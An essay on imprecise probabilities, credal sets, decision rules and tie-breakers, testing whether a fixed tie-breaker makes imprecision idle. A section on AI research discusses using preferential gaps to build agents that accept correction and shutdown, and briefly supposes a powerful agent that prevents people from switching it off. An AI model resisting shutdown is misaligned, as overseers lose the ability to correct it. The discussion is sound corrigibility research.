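# Is imprecision idle once a tie-breaker fixes what an agent does?

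## Sets of probabilities, permissible acts and tie-breakers

Imprecise probability models represent an agent's beliefs with a set of probability functions instead of a single function. Statisticians, economists, engineers and philosophers use them when the evidence is too thin to fix exact probabilities. When different acts are best under different functions in the set, the agent needs a tie-breaker, a further rule for choosing one of several acceptable acts. Some critics hold that the tie-breaker makes the set pointless, since an agent with a single probability function could have acted in the same way.

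### Expected utility and sparse evidence

In the orthodox theory an agent has a probability function, which gives each proposition a number between 0 and 1, and a utility function, which measures how much the agent values each outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives the example of a bet that gains $50 if it rains and loses $4 if it does not. If utility is linear in money, so that each extra dollar is worth as much as the one before, the bet is worth 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 4 = 6.8 to an agent who thinks rain 20% likely. Refusing is worth 0, so the agent accepts. A *precise Bayesian* has one probability function and one utility function, and always picks an act with the highest expected utility from the *menu* of available acts.

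This theory demands an exact probability even where the evidence hardly suggests one. Sometimes the demand is harmless. If a biased coin has landed heads in 83% of several thousand tosses, confidence in heads on the next toss should be close to 83%. Almost nobody has evidence about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but 50% is plainly about right. It is harder to give an exact probability in Elga's third case, where a stranger on the street pulls a regular tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and we must say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. There are no relevant statistics and no obvious symmetries, and 54%, 91% and 18% all seem arbitrary. A natural answer is a range, such as 0.1 to 0.8. Let H be the proposition that the next object is toothpaste, and let its probability be that interval.

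Elga sets out this answer in order to reject it, but it has serious defenders. The philosopher James Joyce holds that imprecise beliefs are the proper response to unspecific evidence. The philosopher Isaac Levi wrote that in some cases "making a numerically determinate judgment would be unwarranted and arbitrary". The statistician Peter Walley regarded lack of information as the most important source of imprecision. In their view, even an agent with unlimited computing power would go wrong by settling on 0.54 if it had only the same three objects to go on.

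The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates Joyce's reasoning with two coins. Long experience shows that one is fair, while nobody knows anything about the bias of the other. A precise Bayesian who reasons from symmetry gives heads a probability of 0.5 for both coins, so these probabilities do not reflect the difference in the amount of evidence. With sets of probabilities, the known coin gets the single value 0.5 and the unknown coin gets the whole interval from 0 to 1. Precise Bayesians reply that the 0.5 for the known coin is resilient, so one more toss hardly changes it, while the 0.5 for the unknown coin shifts easily. This records the difference in evidence, but it does not justify preferring to bet on the known coin, because both bets have the same expected utility.

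A related argument concerns declining bets. If one side of a bet has expected value e, the other has −e, so a precise Bayesian finds at least one side of every bet acceptable, however little they know. Someone who has really suspended judgement might want neither. Defenders of imprecision disagree about how much follows from such cases. Mahtani explains in *Imprecise Probabilities* that Joyce thinks poor evidence can require an imprecise state, while others think it only permits one.

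A *credal set* is the set of probability functions that represents an agent's imprecise beliefs. The term is Levi's; others, following Bas van Fraassen, call it a representor. A common picture is a committee whose members each have exact opinions. Whatever holds for every member holds for the agent, so if they all give H a probability of at least 0.1, the agent is at least 10% confident in H. Where members differ, for instance on whether H is more likely than not, the agent has no settled view.

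One could still pick a single probability from the set and decide as before. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, illustrates the drawback with a coin whose probability of heads lies somewhere between 0.28 and 0.7. Of the six bets he offers, one is best if the probability is below 0.4, another if it is between 0.4 and two thirds, and a third if it is higher. Nothing in the evidence favours any of those ranges, so an arbitrary choice of number settles what the agent does.

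### Three rules for choosing with a credal set

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, compare three rules that work with the whole set:

- *Maximality*: an act is permissible unless some other act on the menu has higher expected utility under every member of the credal set.
- *E-admissibility*: an act is permissible only if it has the highest expected utility on the menu under at least one member of the credal set.
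- *Maximin expected utility*, or Gamma-maximin: rank acts by their lowest expected utility over the credal set and choose one from the top.

If the set has only one member, each rule reduces to maximizing expected utility.

The agent now faces a bet that pays 15 if H is true and loses 10 if H is false. If H has probability p, the bet's expected value is 15p − 10(1 − p), or 25p − 10, and declining is worth 0. The bet is worth −7.5 at p = 0.1 and 10 at p = 0.8, and it breaks even at p = 0.4. Neither accepting nor declining is better under every member of the set, so maximality permits both. Each is best under some member, so E-admissibility permits both too. Under maximin, the agent declines, because the bet's worst case is −7.5 and declining guarantees 0.

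Maximality and E-admissibility always agree on a menu of two acts. An example from Schervish and colleagues, adapted here to H, shows that they can disagree on a menu of three. Act f pays 1 if H is true and nothing otherwise, act g pays 1 if H is false and nothing otherwise, and act h pays 0.4 either way. Since h is better than f when p is below 0.4, and better than g when p is above 0.6, neither rival is better than h throughout the set, and maximality permits all three acts. E-admissibility excludes h because at every value of p either f or g has an expected value of at least 0.5. Maximin nevertheless selects h, because its lowest expected value is 0.4, against 0.1 for f and 0.2 for g.

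Maximality permits an act if, for each rival, the act's expected value is at least as high as the rival's under some member of the credal set, and that member may differ from rival to rival. E-admissibility requires a single member under which the act's expected value is at least as high as that of every rival. The difference disappears if the agent may randomize. Tossing a fair coin to choose between f and g is worth 0.5 under every member, which is more than h is worth, so maximality now excludes h too. Walley proved that, in general, the two rules coincide when the agent can mix its options freely and the credal set is convex and closed, meaning that it contains all mixtures of its members and its own boundary.

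Maximin ranks any two acts the same way whatever other acts are available, and it leaves a choice open only when two acts have exactly the same worst case. The other rules often leave more than one act permissible. Of Troffaes's six bets on the coin, four are maximal and three are E-admissible. Maximin selects a single bet, which pays 2.35 however the coin lands and is not the best bet at any probability in the interval.

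### Gaps that a small improvement does not close

Accepting and declining the bet on H are not tied in the ordinary sense, since a small bonus to either option breaks an ordinary tie. A precise Bayesian who gives H a probability of exactly 0.4 values the bet at 0 and is indifferent. This agent must accept if 1 is added to both payoffs of the bet, and must decline if it is instead paid 1 for declining.

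For the agent with the credal set, both acts remain permissible after either change. With 1 added to its payoffs, the bet is worth between −6.5 and 11, a range that still includes 0. If the agent instead gets 1 for declining, it compares a sure 1 with a bet worth between −7.5 and 10, a range that includes 1. Declining becomes impermissible only once the bonus for accepting exceeds 7.5, and accepting becomes impermissible only once the bonus for declining exceeds 10.

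A *preferential gap* is a lack of preference between two options that survives a small improvement to either. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes this attitude as insensitive to mild sweetening. Someone with it has no preference between A and B, and prefers a slightly improved A to the original, but still has no preference between the improved A and B. Mark Kaplan drew the same distinction between indifference, which is a judgement that two things are equally good, and indecision, which involves no such judgement.

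According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, indifference and a preference gap lead to different behaviour, because small improvements break indifference but leave gaps open. A single choice looks the same either way, so the evidence for a gap has to come from several menus. A behaviourist would reply that the agent has to take one option in the end, and that it weakly prefers whichever it takes. A maximin agent has no gaps. It ranks the bet 7.5 below declining, and would accept if offered a bonus of more than 7.5.

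### Tie-breakers and the composite agent

The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that incomparable options would paralyse an agent. Defenders of sets of probabilities answer that leaving some options incomparable was one of the reasons for using sets. That is a fair reply, but an agent who is offered a bet still has to choose, because letting the offer lapse is also a decision.

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, give the decision maker two preference relations. The first ranks one act above another only if every prior in the set supports the ranking, so it leaves some pairs of acts unranked. The second must be complete, because a decision has to be made eventually. They warn that if a theory stops at the incomplete relation, people's choices between unranked acts may fail even basic tests of consistency such as transitivity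 (whoever prefers a to b and b to c should prefer a to c). They fill the gaps with maximin over the same set of priors. They also note that institutions often use a default, as when a criminal court acquits because it cannot establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

A *tie-breaker* is a fixed rule that picks one act when several are permissible. A coin toss could do the job, but a deterministic rule gives the same response to the same menu every time. The main deterministic kinds are these:

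- *A fixed member of the credal set.* The agent takes the permissible act that is best under one chosen function. If that function gives H the midpoint, 0.45, the bet is worth 1.25 and the agent accepts; a function that gives H 0.3 makes it worth −2.5, and the agent declines. Elga considers a midpoint rule of this sort, under which a ticket that pays $100 if H is true is worth exactly $45, and complains that it robs imprecision of its point.
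- *The worst case.* The agent takes the permissible act with the highest minimum expected utility. Levi's own theory has two stages, with E-admissibility first and then further tests such as a "security index". The order matters. Maximin over f, g and h selects h, but E-admissibility followed by a comparison of lowest expected utilities selects g, since h has already gone.
- *The status quo.* Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory*, drops the assumption that preferences are complete and adds one of inertia: the agent accepts an alternative only if it prefers the alternative to the status quo. If several alternatives all pass that test, the agent needs another rule to choose among them.
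- *Deferring to a human.* The agent hands over the decision whenever more than one act is permissible. Its own response is fixed, but what finally happens depends on the person.
- *An outside ranking.* The agent orders the permissible acts by something other than expected utility, for instance by how little they interfere with the world. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contains a possible ingredient, a measure of how far an act shifts the expected values of auxiliary quantities, such as whether the off-switch still works. The paper puts caution into a separate utility term, but a similar measure could rank permissible acts.

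Several of these rules lead an agent to decline the bet on H, which makes them look more alike than they are. Suppose the agent already holds the bet and may drop it at no cost. The agent still chooses between the same two prospects, and only the starting point has changed.

| Tie-breaker | Offered the bet | Already holding the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed member with H at 0.45 | accepts | keeps it |
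| Worst case | declines | drops it |
| Status quo | declines | keeps it |
| Deferring to a human | asks | asks |
| Least intervention | declines, if betting interferes more | keeps it, if dropping it interferes more |

The credal set, the permissibility rule and the tie-breaker together make up the *composite agent*, which chooses one act from each menu. Observers see only what the composite agent does, so someone who watches it accept the bet on H cannot tell whether it has a credal set and a midpoint tie-breaker or just believes H to degree 0.45.

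### Why credal sets interest AI researchers

Researchers who propose credal sets for AI agents mainly hope to make the agents cautious, deferential to people and free of any incentive to resist correction. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) aims for caution, with agents that choose by lower expectations over a set of models closely related to a credal set. *AIXI with general utility functions* recasts the beliefs of AIXI, an idealized and uncomputable Bayesian agent, as credal sets with a maximin rule, though it places any safety application much later. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a robot that can act, do nothing or defer to a human. They prove that if the human's rationality is limited, the robot will remain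 under supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what the human wants, and they argue that it must also allow for options the human cannot compare. The hope about correction rests on preferential gaps. An agent with such a gap between continuing to run and being switched off would have no reason to give up even a little to secure either. Caution and deference can also be achieved in other ways. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) is pessimistic across several models of the world and can let a mentor choose for it. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) obtain similar behaviour from a single prior, by having the agent take seriously the possibility of a very large loss and hand control to a mentor when its predicted value falls too low.

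## The objection, premise by premise

The complaint that a fixed tie-breaker makes a credal set pointless can take the form of a short argument:

1. With a deterministic tie-breaker, the composite agent picks one act from each menu.
2. Some precise Bayesian, perhaps with an odd prior or utility function, picks the same acts.
3. How safe an agent is depends only on what it does.
4. So the credal set adds nothing, and any safety benefit comes from the tie-breaker.

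If premises 1 to 3 are all true, some precise Bayesian is exactly as safe as the composite agent. The conclusion in 4 is much stronger because it also includes a claim about what each part of the composite agent contributes to that safety, which none of the premises address.

### What the premises need

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, but only for an agent whose tie-breaker stays the same, and people often have nothing so stable. *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (Lennertz 2022) retells a case from the philosopher Sarah Moss, in which an elderly mother must move in with one of two siblings in distant cities. After much agonizing, one sibling decides that she will be happier with them, so they refuse to trade five local bus tickets that she could use for 5,000 frequent flyer miles. The next morning, with no new evidence, the sibling leans the other way, expects to be flying out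 on visits, and refuses to trade 5,000 miles for six bus tickets. Accepting both trades would have gained them a ticket. Moss thinks this person may have been rational throughout. On her account, someone with imprecise beliefs has to identify with one precise probability when making a decision but may identify with another later, so Premise 1 does not cover such a person.

The premise also depends on what counts as part of a menu. An agent that breaks ties in favor of the status quo declines the bet on H if it doesn't already hold it, but keeps the bet if it does. Such an agent picks one act from each menu only if the menu includes the agent's starting position. A precise Bayesian who cares only about money then has to match choices that vary with the starting position, which it does not care about.

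It is easy to find a precise Bayesian who matches a single choice. Declining the bet on H fits a probability for H below 0.4, and accepting it fits one above 0.4. But Premise 2 requires one prior and one utility function that fit the choices from every menu. Decision theorists establish such matches with representation theorems. As *Revealed Rationality* (2026) explains, such a theorem shows that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective, such as a probability measure together with a utility function, rationalizes it.

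An agent can pick one act from each menu and still violate the axioms. Someone who takes an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry and a cherry over an apple makes a definite choice from each pair, but no utility function over the fruits yields all three choices. So premise 2 needs its own support, and it looks doubtful for some agents. *How to be imprecise and yet immune to sure loss* considers an agent who uses a precise probability function as a stand-in when it has to decide, and drops that function as it learns more. The paper argues that this agent need not act like a precise Bayesian, because it may be open to a sure loss. Elga's pair of bets on H raises a similar problem for an agent that judges each bet separately.

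The words "perhaps with an odd prior or utility function" make the objector's claim easier to defend, but they may weaken it too much, since all behaviour maximizes some utility function if utility is defined loosely enough.

Premise 3 is plausible if "what the agent does" includes what it would do on menus it has not faced, after new evidence, and when it has a chance to alter itself. If the phrase covers only the choices the agent has made so far, a matching Bayesian is much easier to find, but premise 3 is false, because two agents can choose alike in every test and differently afterwards. The objector has to use the same reading in premises 2 and 3, and the broader reading makes premise 2 hard to establish.

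There is also a reason to doubt premise 3 on the wide reading. If the overseers can inspect the credal set, they can see which decisions rest on a settled view and which rest on the tie-breaker, and step in where they think the tie-breaker is a poor guide. A matching Bayesian shows them only one number for H. This difference in what people can find out about the agent can matter for safety even when the choices are the same.

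### The missing premise about credit

Suppose all three premises are true. The precise Bayesian who matches the composite agent has neither a credal set nor a rule for choosing among the acts that a credal set leaves open. If the set adds nothing because an agent without one could have acted the same way, the tie-breaker adds nothing for the same reason. The premises treat the two components alike, so they cannot show that one of them alone explains what the agent does.

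To reach 4, the objector must add a premise about what gets credit for behaviour. One candidate is that a component gets no credit for behaviour that something without it could have produced. This premise is far too strong. A long enough printed table of sums would give the same answers as an adding machine, but the machine's gears still produce its answers.

A second candidate attributes the choice to whatever settles it at the end. This singles out the tie-breaker but leaves out what determines the options it applies to. An agent that uses maximality and declines bets whenever declining is permissible will decline the bet on H if its credal set gives H a probability between 0.1 and 0.8. If the set instead ranged from 0.5 to 0.8, the bet would be worth between 2.5 and 10, so declining would not be permissible and the agent would accept, with the same tie-breaker. An agent with the original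 set and a midpoint tie-breaker would also accept. So the agent's choice about this bet depends on both the credal set and the tie-breaker.

For some tie-breakers, the objector is still right that imprecision is idle. If the agent always takes the act that is best under one fixed member of the set, the other members never rule that act out, because it is permissible under both maximality and E-admissibility. Unless two acts tie for best under the fixed member, deleting the other members would not change any choice.

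### Elga on strict rules

Elga is considering this sort of tie-breaker when he attacks what he calls strict rules, which turn imprecise beliefs into exact betting odds. His larger aim is to show that perfectly rational agents have precise probabilities. He argues that more permissive rules let an agent reject both of his bets on H, even though accepting both would guarantee a profit. Strict rules avoid that result, but only because they make the agent bet as if it had a precise probability.

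Elga's main example is the midpoint rule, which assigns a value of exactly $45 to a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. He thinks that if three objects from a stranger's bag do not single out an exact probability, it would be very strange for them to single out exact betting odds. If exact odds are acceptable in such a case, he sees no good reason to object to exact probabilities.

An agent that follows the midpoint rule literally does not act like a precise Bayesian. Lennertz notes that Joyce and Moss both find the rule incoherent as a general rule, and the running example shows how it can be. Suppose that the next object must be toothpaste, an animal or something else, and that the credal set contains three probability functions, each of which gives 0.8 to a different possibility and 0.1 to the other two. Each possibility then ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 and has a midpoint of 0.45, so the midpoints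 add up to 1.35. An agent that applied the rule to each proposition separately would pay $44 for a $100 ticket on each possibility, spending $132 on three tickets that are certain to pay $100 between them.

Lennertz repairs the argument by replacing the midpoint with a single probability function from the set and requiring the agent always to act on it. He then puts the challenge as a dilemma. An agent cannot sensibly act as if rain were both 10% and 80% likely. But if it picks a number in between and always acts on it, it is hard to see in what sense its belief is imprecise.

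Not every deterministic rule is strict in this sense. A maximin agent pays at most $10 for the ticket on H, since the ticket's lowest expected value is $10. It asks for at least $80 to issue such a ticket to someone else, because on the worst view in its set the expected payout is $80. Its behaviour is as definite as the midpoint agent's, but it has no single price for buying and selling the ticket. Elga groups maximin with the permissive rules because it can lead an agent to turn down both of his bets.

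His argument is also about what rationality requires, and a tie-breaker need not be a requirement of rationality. Given the same evidence, one designer might have an agent act on a function that gives H a probability of 0.45, and another might choose a function that gives it 0.3. The first agent would pay up to $45 for the ticket and the second up to $30, but neither designer has to claim that the evidence justifies only that price. A defender of imprecision can say that the evidence doesn't settle the odds and that the designer chose them for some other reason.

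Elga could still ask why an arbitrary price is better than an arbitrary belief. *Should you go with your best guess?*, an essay against precise Bayesianism, suggests an answer. It treats degrees of belief as judgements of how plausible outcomes are, which a person then uses to make decisions, rather than as the odds the person would accept or a distribution that rationalizes their choices afterwards. Someone who has to act may need a definite choice without having grounds for a definite belief. I think this answers the charge that imprecise beliefs lose their point, but it leaves open whether they ever lead to different acts.

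### The objection in debates about AI

A forum commenter made the point about acts directly in a discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, a post about the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to build AI agents that people can shut down. Thornley had remarked that agents with many preferential gaps may behave quite differently from expected-utility maximizers. The commenter doubted this, arguing that an agent with gaps, even infinitely many, lacks only a fairly simple function that breaks ties between things about which it is already almost indifferent. The commenter thought that any such function would turn the agent back into an expected-utility maximizer, and that the choice of function would be unlikely to make an important difference. On this view, the only hope would be an agent that never had or acquired a tie-breaker.

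Elga attacks the motive for imprecision, and his argument would hold even if strict rules were perfectly good guides to action. The commenter instead questions its effect on behaviour, an objection that doesn't depend on whether evidence can justify an interval.

The commenter's claim that any tie-breaker restores an expected-utility maximizer is a very general form of premise 2, and the commenter offers no proof of it. The gap in the bet on H also doesn't fit the commenter's description of gaps as near-indifference, since it survives a bonus of up to 7.5 for accepting or 10 for declining, which is large relative to the stakes of 15 and 10. The commenter's view that the choice of tie-breaker hardly matters is also hard to reconcile with the conclusion in 4, because if tie-breakers are much alike, the tie-breaker can hardly be what makes an agent safe.

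In a later exchange, the same commenter claimed that for any interesting and capable agent with incomplete preferences, someone could build a similarly powerful agent with complete preferences, often trivially, and that the complete agent would often be simpler and more natural. This claim is weaker than premise 2, because agents of similar power can behave very differently. For example, one may allow people to switch it off while the other prevents them.

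The commenter allowed that incomplete preferences might be a promising tool for a designer who wants something unusual, such as total indifference to shutdown, but added that a powerful agent of this kind would still tend to get what it wants, which may not be what people want. That is a fair warning about relying on shutdown alone, but it does not show that the complete agent would be as easy to switch off. If the complete agent were indifferent to shutdown, its indifference would be the ordinary kind, which a small improvement to either outcome breaks.

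### Three meanings of "idle"

Calling the credal set idle may mean that it makes no difference to behaviour. This is the commenter's main charge, and it is true if one precise Bayesian would make all the same choices as the composite agent. One would if the tie-breaker follows a fixed member of the set, but this is much less obvious if the tie-breaker is maximin or a status quo rule.

It may also mean that the set plays no part in explaining the behaviour. Whether an agent with a midpoint tie-breaker differs from one that believes H to degree 0.45 depends on what imprecise beliefs are, and Carr (2019) observes that there is no orthodox account of how they are manifested in behaviour or how their function differs from that of precise ones. Lennertz offers one account, on which a person who acts on a precise probability accepts a claim about how likely something is, roughly as one can take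 a claim as given when making a decision without believing it. The person still has the imprecise belief, which limits what they may accept.

*Should you go with your best guess?* gives an example with more at stake. Someone may be unable to say whether a pause in AI development would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, and so decide on other grounds, such as a moral constraint on certain kinds of action. An observer could invent a probability that makes the decision look calculated, but the person never made that calculation. A description that mentions the suspended judgement and the constraint gives the person's actual reasons.

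Finally, a set may be idle in the sense that it is no use to a designer. But it can be useful even where a matching Bayesian exists, because the designer has to find that Bayesian. A designer who wants an agent to bet as if H were 45% likely should just give it that probability. But if the agent is meant to leave things alone whenever its evidence does not settle which act is better, writing down a set and a default may be easier than searching for an odd prior and utility function that yield the same choices. The commenter's claim about simplicity bears on this sense of "idle", and it may be true of some designs but not others.

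The disputes about tie-breakers bear on different parts of the argument:

| Question | What it tests |
|---|---|
| When would a precise Bayesian choose the same acts? | Premise 2 |
| Do some patterns of choice fit no single prior? | Premise 2, across several menus |
| Does an agent that plans ahead close its own preferential gaps? | Premise 2, across sequences of choices |
| What does it mean to act as if one had a prior? | Whether premise 2 has any content, and whether the set helps to explain behaviour |
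| Does the safety come from the tie-breaker alone? | Premise 3, the missing premise about credit, and the set's use to a designer |
| Does the match last when evidence arrives? | Premise 2, over time |

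## When a precise Bayesian would choose the same

Premise 2 is true on every menu if the tie-breaker follows a single member of the credal set. For other tie-breakers, the premise's best support is the complete class theorem, a statistical result that goes back to Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. The theorem concerns a single choice, though the options can be plans for everything the agent will ever do.

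### A tie-breaker inside the credal set

Let q be a member of the credal set, and suppose the agent breaks ties by choosing, among the permissible acts, one with the highest expected utility under q. On any menu, an act a that is best under q is E-admissible by definition, and it is maximal because no other act has higher expected utility under q. Since a is therefore permissible, the agent chooses a or an act that ties with it under q.

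A precise Bayesian with prior q could therefore make all the same choices as this agent. The proof holds for any number of states and any shape of credal set, and only requires that each menu has a best act under q. It does not cover an agent whose permissibility rule is maximin. That rule usually permits only one act, so there is usually no tie to break using q.

Exact ties are a small exception. If two acts tie under q, the precise Bayesian may take either, while the composite agent may consult the rest of its set. Schervish and colleagues point out that Walley's own version of maximality also excludes any act that is worse than a rival in some state and better in none. If q gives probability 0 to the states where such an act differs from its rival, the two tie under q, but the composite agent always takes the rival.

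*Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill 2016) describes two strategies for choosing when preferences are unsettled. Some people rely only on beliefs they hold with enough confidence for the stakes, as a governor might when deciding whether to permit a nuclear plant. Others go on hunches, like an entrepreneur who trusts a gut feeling. If the hunch amounts to a single probability function, this is the same as using a fixed-member tie-breaker. Someone who follows the same hunch every time acts just like someone who firmly believes it.

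Hill also shows that a cautious agent can settle all its open preferences, without reversing any settled ones, and still not follow a fixed prior. The agent compares each act with sure amounts. Of two acts, it prefers the one that is clearly better than a larger sure amount. This procedure yields maximin over a set of priors.

### A tie-breaking prior outside the set

A designer might instead break ties with a prior outside the credal set, such as one that gives H a probability of 0.95. The set sometimes rules out options that a Bayesian with this prior would choose. Such a Bayesian would pay $85 for a ticket that pays $100 if H is true, but the ticket is worth at most $80 under any member of the set, so buying it at $85 is impermissible for the composite agent. At $75, both buying and declining are permissible, and the agent buys because buying has the higher expected value under the tie-breaking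 prior. The agent therefore pays up to $80, like a Bayesian who gives H 0.8, the nearest member of the set.

The same holds for every menu of bets on H alone. The expected utility of such a bet, plotted against the probability of H, is a straight line. Let a be an act that is best at 0.8, and b an act that is worse there. If b's line has a greater slope than a's, b gets even worse relative to a as the probability drops towards 0.1, so a is better under every member and b is impermissible. If b's slope is no greater, b is still worse than a at 0.95, and the tie-breaker rules it out. So the agent is left with acts that are best at 0.8.

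This argument works because, with two states, all probability functions lie on one line, and 0.8 lies between 0.95 and the rest of the set. With three states they fill a triangle, and usually no member of the set lies between the tie-breaking prior and all the other members. Suppose the next object from the stranger's bag must be toothpaste, an animal or something else, and the credal set contains every function that gives each possibility at least 0.1. The probability of H still ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Let the tie-breaking prior give toothpaste 0.95, an animal 0.05 and anything else 0.

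The agent again pays up to $80 for a $100 ticket on toothpaste. It pays up to $10 for a ticket on either of the other possibilities, since buying below that price is better by every member of the set and declining above it is better by the tie-breaker. A precise Bayesian with linear utility who pays these prices must have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and so values the animal ticket and the "something else" ticket equally. Suppose the choice is now between the animal ticket and the "something else" ticket with $1 added. The members of the set disagree, so the tie-breaking prior decides. It values the first option at $5 and the second at $1, so the agent takes the animal ticket, while the Bayesian takes the "something else" ticket because of the extra dollar.

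### One menu, or one complete plan

If the agent makes only one choice, some precise Bayesian would choose the same under a much wider range of tie-breakers. Here a *state* settles every fact that affects the payoffs, so a bet on H has two states. A *mixture* selects among the acts on the menu with a random device, such as a coin toss. Its payoff in a state is the average of those acts' payoffs in that state, weighted by each act's chance of being selected.

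The complete class theorem implies that, with finitely many states, an act has the highest expected utility on the menu under some prior if no available mixture has a higher payoff in every state. The converse also holds. If a mixture has a higher payoff than the act in every state, it has higher expected utility under every prior. Under each prior, at least one act in the mixture must then also have higher expected utility than the original act, so no prior makes the original act best.

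The proof of the main claim is geometric. With two states, each act is a point on a graph whose horizontal axis shows the payoff if H is true and whose vertical axis shows the payoff if H is false. The mixtures of two acts lie on the line between them, so the acts and their mixtures form a convex region, one that contains the whole line between any two of its points. The points that beat a given act a in both states form a second convex region, the quadrant above and to the right of a. If no available mixture beats a in both states, the two regions do not overlap.

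A straight line can always be drawn between two convex regions that do not overlap. With three states the line becomes a plane, and with more a hyperplane, so the general term is a separating hyperplane. The line has to pass through a, because a belongs to the first region and is the corner of the second. It cannot slope upwards, since it would then cut through the quadrant. Some weighted average of the two payoffs, with no negative weights, is therefore constant along the line. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights are a prior under which no act on the menu has a higher expected payoff than a. The University of Washington notes *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* give the proof of this step as "See the picture!"

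The theorem applies equally to plans that specify what to do after each possible observation. In the notes' example, someone draws one ball from one of two urns and has to guess which urn it came from. Urn 1 holds 10 red, 20 blue and 70 green balls, and urn 2 holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. Guessing urn 2 when the ball came from urn 1 costs 10, and the opposite mistake costs 6. There are eight plans that do not randomize, because each of the three colours can lead to either guess. Four of them are never better than some other plan and are sometimes worse. Each of the remaining four is best for some range of priors:

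| Plan | Expected loss if urn 1 | Expected loss if urn 2 | Best when the probability of urn 1 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess urn 2 | 10 | 0 | below 0.15 |
| Guess urn 1 only after green | 3 | 1.2 | 0.15 to 0.55 |
| Guess urn 1 after green or blue | 1 | 3.6 | 0.55 to 0.71 |
| Always guess urn 1 | 0 | 6 | above 0.71 |

An agent might guess urn 1 only after green, whether out of caution, out of habit or because its designer told it to. A precise Bayesian who gives urn 1 a probability of 0.4 would adopt the same plan. This gives the objector a strong argument that needs no assumption about the tie-breaker. Everything the agent will ever do can be treated as one plan, chosen at the start. Some precise Bayesian would have chosen that plan too, unless a mixture of the available plans would have done better in every state.

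The matching prior can be strange, though. Suppose an agent has to state a number x as its forecast for H, and loses (1 − x)² if H is true and x² if H is false. If H is false, stating 0 loses nothing and every other forecast loses something, so no alternative beats 0 in both states. But a Bayesian who gives H probability p does best by stating p, so only one who is certain that H is false would state 0. The theorem guarantees a matching prior, but that prior may give some states zero probability. The Washington notes add that a choice that is best under a prior with no zeros is always *admissible*, which means that no alternative is better in one state and at least as good in all the others.

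With infinitely many states, there may be no precise Bayesian whose choices match the agent's exactly. According to *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016), Wald's early result covered problems whose parameter space is compact, which for a range of numbers means bounded and including its endpoints. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) gives a more general version, in which an admissible rule is either best under some prior or a limit of rules that are. Estimating a quantity by the plain average of several noisy measurements is an example of such a limit. A Bayesian with a bell-shaped prior shifts that average towards the prior's centre. The shift shrinks as the prior widens, but no bell-shaped prior removes it entirely.

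### Finding the prior inside the credal set

A prior that gives H zero probability would be an odd way to represent an agent whose credal set contains only probabilities of at least 0.1 for H. Schervish and colleagues prove a version of the theorem in which the prior comes from the credal set. Suppose the set is convex and closed, and no mixture of the available acts has higher expected utility than a given act under every member of the set. Then that act maximizes expected utility under at least one member.

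For bets on H, only the axes of the earlier picture change. The horizontal axis now shows each act's expected utility when H has probability 0.1, and the vertical axis shows it when H has probability 0.8. Expected utility at any other probability in the set is a weighted average of these two values, so one act beats another throughout the set if and only if it does so at both ends. The separating line then gives weights for the two ends, and a weight of w on the upper end corresponds to a probability of 0.1 + 0.7w for H. The forecast of 0 is no longer a problem, because a forecast of 0.1 has a lower expected loss at every probability in the set.

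Walley showed that when a menu includes all mixtures of its acts, every maximal act is best under some probability function in the agent's own set. So whether the agent breaks ties by sticking with the status quo, intervening as little as possible or consulting a list its designer drew up, a precise Bayesian with some probability function from that set would make the same choice. If the permissibility rule is E-admissibility, this holds on any single menu, with or without mixtures.

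The result can fail if the credal set is not closed. Schervish and colleagues describe three acts over three states and a convex credal set that lacks part of one edge. One act is not best under any member of the set, but it is still maximal because no mixture of the other two beats it under every member. If we add the boundary point with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, all three acts tie for best at that point, so this act becomes E-admissible. The interval from 0.1 to 0.8 includes its endpoints, so the problem does not arise for H.

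### A choice that no prior supports

The three acts used earlier to separate the permissibility rules also show the limits of the theorem. U pays 1 if H is true, D pays 1 if H is false, and S pays 0.4 either way. An agent that uses maximality and breaks ties by the worst case takes S. No precise Bayesian with linear utility would take S, because whatever the probability of H, at least one of U and D has an expected value of at least 0.5. So if utility has to be linear, premise 2 is false for a single choice on this menu.

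The theorem does not help the objector here because a fair coin toss between U and D beats S in both states. The agent accepted S only because the toss was not on the menu. If the designer adds it, S becomes impermissible and the agent takes the toss. The composite agent's choice then matches a precise Bayesian's, but only because it no longer chooses S, which is still not best under any prior.

A mixture is available only to an agent that will act on the result of the coin toss. If the coin selects U, whose worst case is 0.1, and the agent can still switch to S, its worst-case tie-breaker requires it to switch. A designer can build in a commitment to the result. Without that commitment, a menu without mixtures describes the agent's position better, even though an objector could call such a menu artificial because coins are easy to come by.

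The objector can also give the Bayesian a curved utility function. Suppose 0 and 1 keep their utilities but 0.4 has a utility of 0.6, as it might for someone averse to risk. S is then best whenever the probability of H is between 0.4 and 0.6. The coin toss no longer beats S, because an even chance of 1 or nothing has an expected utility of 0.5.

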